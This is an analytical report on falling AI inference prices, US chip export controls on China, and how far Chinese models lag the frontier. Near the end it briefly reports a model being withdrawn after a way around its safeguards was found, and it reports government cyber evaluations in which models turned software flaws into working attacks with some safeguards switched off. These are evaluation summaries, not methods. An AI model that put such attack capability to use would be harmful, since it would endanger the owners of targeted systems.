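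Not all of the price cuts in 2026 came from lower margins. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Claude Opus 5 and that its lower price reflects this. Cheaper hardware is unlikely to explain the cuts, since accelerators and memory both became more expensive that year.

Du dates the start of faster, competition-driven price cuts to May 2024. The evidence for that date is weaker than it looks, because Du searched for the date with the strongest break and then used a p-value meant for a date chosen in advance. However, Gundlach and colleagues find that prices dropped suddenly for closed models of middling quality but not for open-weight models, which also suggests that margins fell.

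Falling margins shift a cost curve down once without changing its long-run slope. Once a seller's price reaches its running cost, only technical progress can lower the price further, so a forecaster who extends the 11.7-fold rate for mathematics is partly assuming that margins can keep falling. The open-weight rate of a little under 5-fold is a safer basis for forecasts, although technical progress may slow too. Epoch thinks that models probably can't shrink below some size and still do general work well. It also notes that small distilled models tend to do better on tests than in use, which would mean that the measured price decline is faster than the real one.

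### Does Wright's law apply?

There seems to be no published test of Wright's law on inference prices. At a 20% learning rate, prices would fall 5-fold a year only if cumulative production doubled 7.2 times a year, which means the total number of tokens ever produced would have to grow about 150-fold annually. If that total grew 10-fold a year, the learning rate would have to be 38%, about twice the rate for batteries. A learning rate calculated this way would not show that production caused the decline, because Wright's law fits any price that falls at a steady rate while cumulative production grows at a steady rate.

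When Microsoft released Phi 4 in December 2024, the lowest price for GPT-4o's level of performance on GPQA Diamond fell 18-fold in one step, from $2.19 to $0.12, before customers had bought any tokens from the model. Microsoft had found a better way to train a small model, and the gain did not depend on how many tokens anyone had produced before.

Research also drove much of the fall in solar costs, but a better solar cell reaches buyers only after factories install new equipment. A better method for running a model is mostly software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Once a developer publishes a method or releases a model's parameters, any company with suitable chips can use them, regardless of how many tokens that company has already produced.

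Production still matters in some ways. AI chips probably get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, though hardware contributes only a factor of about 1.3 a year to the fall in inference costs. A busy service can gain economies of scale by processing many requests together. Revenue also pays for research, so a company that loses a large market may find fewer improvements, as may happen with solar manufacturers.

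AI can also help improve its own production, which solar panels and batteries cannot do. OpenAI's savings from code that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote are an early example. This feedback depends on how capable the models are and how much computing a company can devote to such work, and only indirectly on how many tokens it has sold.

Tokens differ from manufactured goods in other ways that affect how to read their prices:

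- A watt of solar power is the same in 2010 and 2026, but a token from a better model is a better product. A price per token without a measure of ability therefore says little about progress.
- Developers pay for training before they sell anything and have to recover that cost through the markup. Token prices are for this reason an even weaker guide to production cost than the price of a panel.
- Du points out that buyers can't store tokens or resell them, so nobody can stockpile them like solar panels or smuggle them like memory chips.

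Under Wright's law, anything that cuts token sales slows the decline in inference prices. If most of the decline instead comes from ideas that spread freely, lost sales matter much less, and the forecast depends on how many people are looking for better methods, how much computing power they have for experiments, and whether they publish what they find.

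## What do the current AI chip controls restrict, and how much computing reaches China?

The United States bars the sale of its best AI chips to China, licenses some older ones, and since November 2026 has limited how much computing Chinese companies can rent in other countries. Chinese developers can probably still use about 3 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the same total raw computing power as 3 million Nvidia H100s. Roughly half of that comes from smuggled chips or from data centres abroad, and both amounts are very uncertain.

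### The rules before 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rules, which required licences to send China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. A year later the bureau tightened the rules on both chips and equipment and put more companies on the Entity List, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*. Since then the main threshold for chips has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking tools.

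These rules controlled where chips went and who owned them, but not who used them over the internet. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that this was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor the owner's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. According to guidance from May 2026, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they are, just as their parents do.

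### Licences for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then, the bureau presumed it would refuse applications to sell advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful.

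An exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of every shipment. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, so importing them for testing incurs the 25% American tariff introduced the same month.

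Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The cap applies to each product separately, so the allowance for H200s will stop growing once American buyers move on to newer chips.

The January rule is also more lenient on exports to Chinese companies in China than on exports to their operations abroad. An application to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, while one to send them to the same company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

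Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales in December 2025. The cap is very unlikely to be the reason, because it would limit sales to that level only if American customers had received no more than 80,000. China's policy is a more likely reason. In September 2025, its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The government reportedly barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres that November, and in January 2026 customs officials reportedly told import agents that H200s were not permitted.

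### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Its main provision requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

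According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, which would need roughly a megawatt of power. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

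Press summaries of the rule differ on whom it covers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a restriction on data centres in the embargoed countries, but the legal text covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the customer has its headquarters. For example, a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan needs a licence if it rents enough computing to Alibaba. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions a duty to identify end users, but operators above the threshold also need a licence.

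The rule's 90-day deadline applies to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold, though Johnson applies it to pending chip sales. These data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions", so the rule hasn't yet ended existing rentals. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

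The second provision requires a licence for any advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption doesn't cover the main provision, so an American cloud company can equip a site in Malaysia without a licence under the second provision but still needs a licence to rent much of the site's computing power to a Chinese customer.

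The third provision requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip ordered by certain designers is a restricted AI chip, and it leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. This makes it harder for others to do as Huawei did and get restricted chips from TSMC. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing plan that the government never enforced.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, and doesn't cover rentals below the threshold. It applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't affect chips that stay in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

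The remote-access control is based on the customer's nationality, so moving the chips to another foreign country no longer avoids it. Solar manufacturers, by contrast, avoided duties by moving factories. The remote-access control still depends on operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

Suppliers seem to have reacted at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans. Chinese officials have threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

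### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export control law to remote access. The November rule works indirectly, by putting conditions on the chips that foreign data centres buy. The act could also cover Chinese customers of data centres in the United States, depending on how the Commerce Department used its new power.

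In mid-November the Senate was considering several other proposals, according to the Associated Press. One would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and another would have the Commerce Department track chips after they are sold. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

Supporters of chip controls disagree about remote access. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, prefer the MATCH Act. They argue that when Chinese developers rent chips abroad, American companies earn the profits, and the United States can monitor the developers and cut them off almost instantly. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), expects American policy to fall between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement.

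### Diverted chips

Most estimates of smuggling start from court cases, company audits or gaps in trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up indictments and investigative reports and finds nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. Because many cases never come to light, Epoch estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

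Epoch also notes that the documented 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China got legally or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million. On that basis, diverted chips made up between a fifth and a little over half of the computing inside China at the end of 2025, with a central estimate of about a third.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the total could be well above 1.1 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's figure is compatible with Epoch's interval, especially as it includes most of 2026,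 but it comes from a proprietary database that outsiders can't check.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that such data show $11 billion or more of diverted chips for 2026. The first estimate covers only the Malaysian route, so the difference between the two doesn't measure growth in smuggling.

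The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues think many of the servers in it are AI servers because the average price was $350,000–450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. If each AI server held eight accelerators, $11 billion would buy 200,000 to 250,000 accelerators.

Even well-studied cases are uncertain. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than three times the number of H200s that China has received under licence. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

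### Rented computing

Nobody publishes how much computing Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that they could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud companies hold, out of 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and takes account of what American AI labs rent. The 9 million figure is an upper limit, and actual rentals are probably far lower.

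ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast published in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies would have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the new rule.

### Chinese production

Estimates of Chinese production vary severalfold. A Hudson Institute paper cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip with nearly four times the raw processing power of the H100, so Huawei's output would equal about 240,000 to 610,000 H100s.

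SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei. In its baseline forecast, SMIC uses at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips. With about 80 large dies on a wafer and a 30% yield, that would produce nearly 6 million working dies a year, enough for 2.9 million of the two-die 910C chips. Even after allowing for the 910C's lower performance, this is several times the other estimate. Memory probably explains much of the difference, because the SemiAnalysis figure is for logic dies, and a finished accelerator also needs the high-bandwidth memory that the United States has restricted since December 2024.

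Chinese chips are also spread over smaller sites. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the United States. Site size matters most for training, which works best with many chips in one place, while a company can run a finished model from many smaller sites.

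### Adding it up

The table gives each source in millions of H100-equivalents. It leaves out chips diverted in 2026 and the 2026 output of Chinese firms other than Huawei, so the total may be too low.

| Source of computing | Range | Central figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production through 2025 | – | 1.2 | implied by Epoch AI |
| Diverted chips through 2025 | 0.29–1.6 | 0.66 | Epoch AI |
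| Licensed H200s since December 2025 | – | 0.04 | Grunewald |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.24–0.61 | 0.4 | Institute for Progress, converted |
| Rented abroad in 2026 | 0.67–9 | 1.0 | South China Morning Post for the central figure |

The central figures total 3.3 million, about a sixth of all AI computing sold worldwide since 2022. Diverted and rented chips make up half of that, close to Grunewald's estimate of "almost half", which probably relies on some of the same evidence. The low ends total 2.4 million and the high ends more than 12 million, but nearly all of the high total comes from the upper limit on rentals.

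ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two other totals. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and got about 2.7 million. A colleague who hadn't seen that result estimated how much computing Chinese AI services would need and got about 2.8 million. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in the same direction by chance.

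If the November rule ended all rentals, the central total would fall by about 30%, to 2.3 million. The actual drop will probably be smaller, since the bureau may grant licences and some rentals fall outside the rule. The rule could have a larger effect on growth. In the October forecast, rented computing rises by 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, three to eight times what the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make in 2026.

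## Have chip controls changed how fast AI inference gets cheaper?

Chip controls have probably had little effect on how fast inference gets cheaper, in China or elsewhere. They gave Chinese developers a stronger reason to save computing power, but developers with plenty of chips were adopting many of the same methods. Even a country that got no benefit from better chips would be only about half a year behind on price after three years. The controls do much more to limit how much AI Chinese companies can run.

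### What DeepSeek changed

Most arguments about chip controls and efficiency refer to DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that publishes its models' parameters and technical reports. Its recent models save on computation, memory and data traffic between chips.

The saving in computing comes mainly from sparse (mixture-of-experts) models. V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion and uses 16 billion per output token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the model uses only 8 billion per input token, because most of the input skips the upper half of the network. This suits AI agents, which process far more tokens than they generate.

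Memory is the tighter limit in long conversations. A model stores data about every token it has read and uses that data each time it writes a new one. DeepSeek's newer models merge the data for neighbouring tokens into one entry and look up only the most relevant entries. With a million tokens stored, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computing per token as the earlier V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the stored data, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

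V4.1-Flash also shares stored data between layers and keeps most of it as 4-bit numbers, while V4 mostly used 8-bit numbers. It stores 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed, so the stored data for a million-token conversation fits in less than a gigabyte.

DeepSeek cut delays between chips with code that sends data while the chips are still calculating. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek also used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

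In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). For inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, DeepSeek reports that a typical answer starts within 0.28 seconds and arrives at 138 tokens a second (叶, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027 (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026).

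### A price cut and a price rise

DeepSeek cut its prices in 2026 and then raised them. In May it started a price war in China by making a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. By the end of June it had announced surcharges for busy hours, and in August it raised every V4-Pro price.

The table uses figures from ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* and Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). The last column gives the cost of the coding job priced earlier on Claude Fable, in which the model rereads 10 million tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 50,000.

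| V4-Pro price, yuan per million tokens | Reread input | New input | Output | Coding job, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price before the discount | 0.1 | 12 | 24 | 4.60 |
| After the 75% cut | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 1.15 |
| From August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.08 |
| From August, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 6.15 |

At peak hours, the job cost more than five times as much in August as in May. DeepSeek's running costs can hardly have risen that much, so either demand had exceeded what its chips could serve or the May price was too low to last.

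In September, V4.1-Flash cut the off-peak cost of the job to 9 US cents, at the prices reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). V4-Pro cost about 45 cents off-peak at the time, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. DeepSeek rates the two models' underlying abilities as comparable. If they are, the price of that ability fell fivefold in four weeks, but it fell by less than half from May, when the job cost about 16 cents on V4-Pro.

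### Did scarcity cause the savings?

An article from the American think tank Brookings makes the case for induced efficiency, arguing that "scarcity fosters innovation." *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower chip-to-chip links. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says DeepSeek's software partly made up for the slower links.

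The details fit this account, because DeepSeek used less of what the controls made scarce, such as high-bandwidth memory. But the worldwide memory shortage of 2026 gave American developers a reason to use less of it too.

Developers with plenty of chips used several of the same methods, sometimes earlier. Google researchers published sparse language models in 2017, and Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was one. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token and stores most of them as 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek says the idea that made reading input cheaper in V4.1-Flash came from YOCO, a 2024 design whose inventors included Microsoft researchers.

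DeepSeek's clearest lead was in shrinking the stored data. Somala reports in *Ban the H20* that an earlier DeepSeek method cut its size by over 90%. The closed American labs rarely publish such details, so outsiders don't know whether they had an equivalent method. Anthropic cut its charge for rereading stored text by 75%, which suggests that it either found large savings too or gave up some of its margin.

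Somala argues that efficiency could outweigh the chip shortage, since a country with a fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. That efficiency figure is close to the 27-fold gap between the prices of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. But a price gap includes the seller's margin, and this one soon narrowed. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, against $2.19 for R1, so most of DeepSeek's advantage was over one expensive model, o1. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, competitors with more chips can copy them.

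A chip shortage can also slow research, because testing ideas takes computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and estimates that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The rest would have needed more, but Chinese labs have far more than eight.

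The controls therefore probably affected which savings Chinese developers looked for more than how fast they found them. Another Brookings article attributes the focus on efficiency partly to limited capital and government priorities, which would have mattered under free trade too. Any extra progress would also have made inference cheaper outside China.

### Cheap open models and prices elsewhere

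Chinese open-weight models can lower prices in other countries because customers can switch to them and any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. According to Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, one outside host charges $0.135 per million input tokens and $0.54 per million output tokens for the model, slightly below DeepSeek's own off-peak prices of $0.15 and $0.60. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that American companies are moving routine tasks to cheap open-weight models.

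The timing of price changes gives mixed support to the idea that these models pushed prices down everywhere:

- **R1, January 2025.** OpenAI's much cheaper o3-mini followed within days, but OpenAI had announced it a month before R1 came out. R1 may have affected its price, but not its development.
- **V4, April 2026.** OpenAI and Anthropic were raising prices and limiting use at the time, as were Chinese developers, according to Fortune (2026). Two months later OpenAI still charged $5/$30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.
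- **Kimi K3, summer 2026.** Moonshot, another Chinese developer, charged $3/$15 for this model, about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). In April its Kimi model had cost only $4 for output. By the end of September OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2/$10, was cheaper than K3.

The two indexes of what customers pay also differ in timing. Ramp's peaked in late February, two months before V4, while Silicon Data's began falling in late May, just after DeepSeek made its discount permanent.

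Competition from open models probably brought forward some price cuts, especially for cheap models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. No study seems to compare similar models with and without a strong open-weight rival, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The controls contributed to these cuts only if they led Chinese companies to publish their models. Rhodium Group thinks the controls encouraged this. But Meta released its Llama models openly when it had plenty of chips, so companies have other reasons to publish.

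### Chips for China or for America

Controls could also make AI cheaper in the United States by leaving more chips for American buyers. The most detailed public estimate is in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress. It finds that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 needs eight of the same kind, so

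100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

This assumes that the supply of memory is fixed, so every stack used in an H200 is unavailable for a B200. IFP therefore presents the figure as a maximum. Because a B200 is much more powerful than an H200, American customers would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

The estimate applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting them would take chips from Americans.

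Even the maximum exports would have only a modest effect on American prices. IFP thinks the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million H200s. If Nvidia made all of them from scratch, the United States would lose the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 6.5% of its expected supply for 2026. If each 1% cut in supply raised the price of computing by 2%, the price would rise by 13%. When inference gets 5.3 times cheaper every year, that rise would offset about four weeks of price declines.

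Only about 40,000 H200s seem to have reached China, so the actual effect must have been far smaller. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which uses up some of the supply that export controls would otherwise leave for Americans.

Demand has moved prices more than chip controls have. The typical H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, even though Nvidia could not yet sell the chip to China.

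### A country without better chips

Suppose inference gets 7 times cheaper each year, and better hardware contributes a factor of 1.4. A country that gets all the software improvements but no better chips still sees prices fall 7 ÷ 1.4 = 5-fold a year. After three years it pays 1.4³ = 2.7 times as much as everyone else. Other countries paid that price about half a year earlier. In general,

delay = years without better chips × ln(hardware factor) ÷ ln(total factor)

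The table replaces these round numbers with current estimates. Epoch AI's figure for hardware is 1.3, and Gundlach and colleagues' overall figure for science questions is 5.3.

| Case | Total yearly fall | Hardware factor | Price after three years, relative to elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 7-fold | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6 months |
| Current estimates | 5.3-fold | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6 months |
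| Fast price decline | 10-fold | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4 months |
| Slow price decline | 3-fold | 1.3 | 2.2 | 9 months |
| Fast hardware progress | 5.3-fold | 1.7 | 5.2 | 12 months |

The last row probably overstates the delay. It uses Somala's figure that processing power per chip triples every two years, but newer chips also cost more, and inference often has to wait for memory, which has improved more slowly.

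China still gets some hardware gains, since Huawei's chips are improving and some Nvidia chips still arrive. But Chinese chips start out more expensive per unit of computing. If that doubled the cost of inference, it would add about five months to the delay.

The result is much more sensitive to software. By current estimates, software and other causes make inference about 4.1 times cheaper each year. If the chip shortage lowered that factor to 3.5, the country would pay about 3.5 times as much after three years, and the delay would grow from six months to nine. The same would happen if American developers found better methods and kept them secret.

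### What a shortage does to quantity

The calculation assumes that buyers can get as much computing as they are willing to pay for. In a shortage, providers may have to turn customers away or raise prices until enough of them stop buying.

DeepSeek has shown signs of such a shortage since it released V4. It said V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because high-end computing was in short supply, and it expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once more Huawei chips arrived. Instead, the price had risen by August. DeepSeek also allowed only a fifth as many simultaneous requests to V4-Pro as to V4-Flash.

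Two prices for V4.1-Flash give a rough measure of what the shortage adds at busy times. DeepSeek charges $1.20 per million output tokens at peak hours in Beijing, while DeepInfra, an American host, normally charges $0.60 at any hour. The shortage can be large even when such gaps are small, because list prices don't show how many customers can't get enough computing.

Better software lets a country do more with a limited number of chips, but mostly on tasks AI can already do. At 4.1-fold software progress a year, a fixed stock of chips could run about four times as many of last year's tasks. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best model rises at least 3-fold a year. Because computing also gets cheaper, the amount of computing the best model needs rises about 4-fold a year, so the same chips could run only about a quarter as many tasks on each year's best model as on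 the previous year's.

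## Do chip controls delay the spread of AI capabilities?

Chinese developers have usually matched the best American models within four to eight months, and this lag did not clearly grow as the United States tightened chip controls between 2022 and mid-2026. The controls have done more to limit how many users Chinese companies can serve than to widen the lag. The lag may now grow, because several Chinese developers reportedly postponed new models in November 2026, the month the United States restricted the chips they rent abroad.

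AI capabilities can spread to another country in three ways: its developers build a model as good as the best one, its users get access to the best model, or its businesses and public services come to rely on AI. These can happen separately. For example, most countries have no frontier developer, but people there can usually buy access to a new American model soon after its release.

That access can end abruptly. Rhodium Group describes how all users lost access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, when the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to a shutdown under export controls. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded.

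China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though Rhodium Group calls these targets vague. A six-month-old model would be good enough for most of this work, so wide use probably depends more on the number of chips available to run it than on having the best model.

### How evaluators measure the lag

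Capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of ability and the first model from another country or group to match it. Two models rarely get the same score, and each takes a different mix of tests, so evaluators borrow a method from school examinations called item response theory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, uses its simplest form:

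probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The method estimates both from the results, so it can compare models that took different tests. The evaluator then checks when American models first reached the same ability.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. V4-Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The tests in DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but British government evaluators have reported broadly similar lags for open models.

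The lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) separates a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the backward measure. On the forward measure, Chinese developers would need about 9 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had released to a restricted group in April. The forward figure is a forecast from trend lines, with a plausible range of about 7 to 14 months.

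The table collects the main estimates. Several use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes with a similar method. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the ECI to compare open-weight and closed models. The British figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder.

| Models compared with the frontier | Period | Lag in months | Source |
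|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average | 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, average | estimate of October 2025 | 3 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight models, average | January–May 2026 | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight models | start of 2025 | 6–10 | The Decoder |
| Open-weight models | by mid-2026 | 4–7 | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
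| Kimi K3, on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, areas Chinese developers have worked hard on, while the ECI also includes mathematics tests on which Kimi K3 did badly.

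A gap in ECI points doesn't convert neatly into months either. Edwards and Emberson put the open-weight gap in early 2026 at 8 points. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier scores rise 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points would be about seven months, but the measured lag was four. Scores jump when a new model appears, so an average pace can mislead over short periods.

### Why test scores can understate the gap

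Developers can train on public tests or on very similar problems. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

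Percentage gaps also shrink as tests become easy. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 10–15% on average over the year before, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Stanford's AI Index, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models earlier in the year. But GPT-5.5 scores 95.5% on GPQA Diamond and V4-Pro scores 90.4%, which means V4-Pro makes about twice as many mistakes. The gap is far wider on tests where no model scores close to the maximum.

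Computer security is one such area. The British and American evaluators gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The strongest American models gained full control of the target on 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

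Companies also use their best models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its restricted release. Any such delay adds to the true gap between developers.

However, the gap between what ordinary customers can do with American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in these tests, at least for hacking, because the evaluators switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

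### Did the lag change after the rules?

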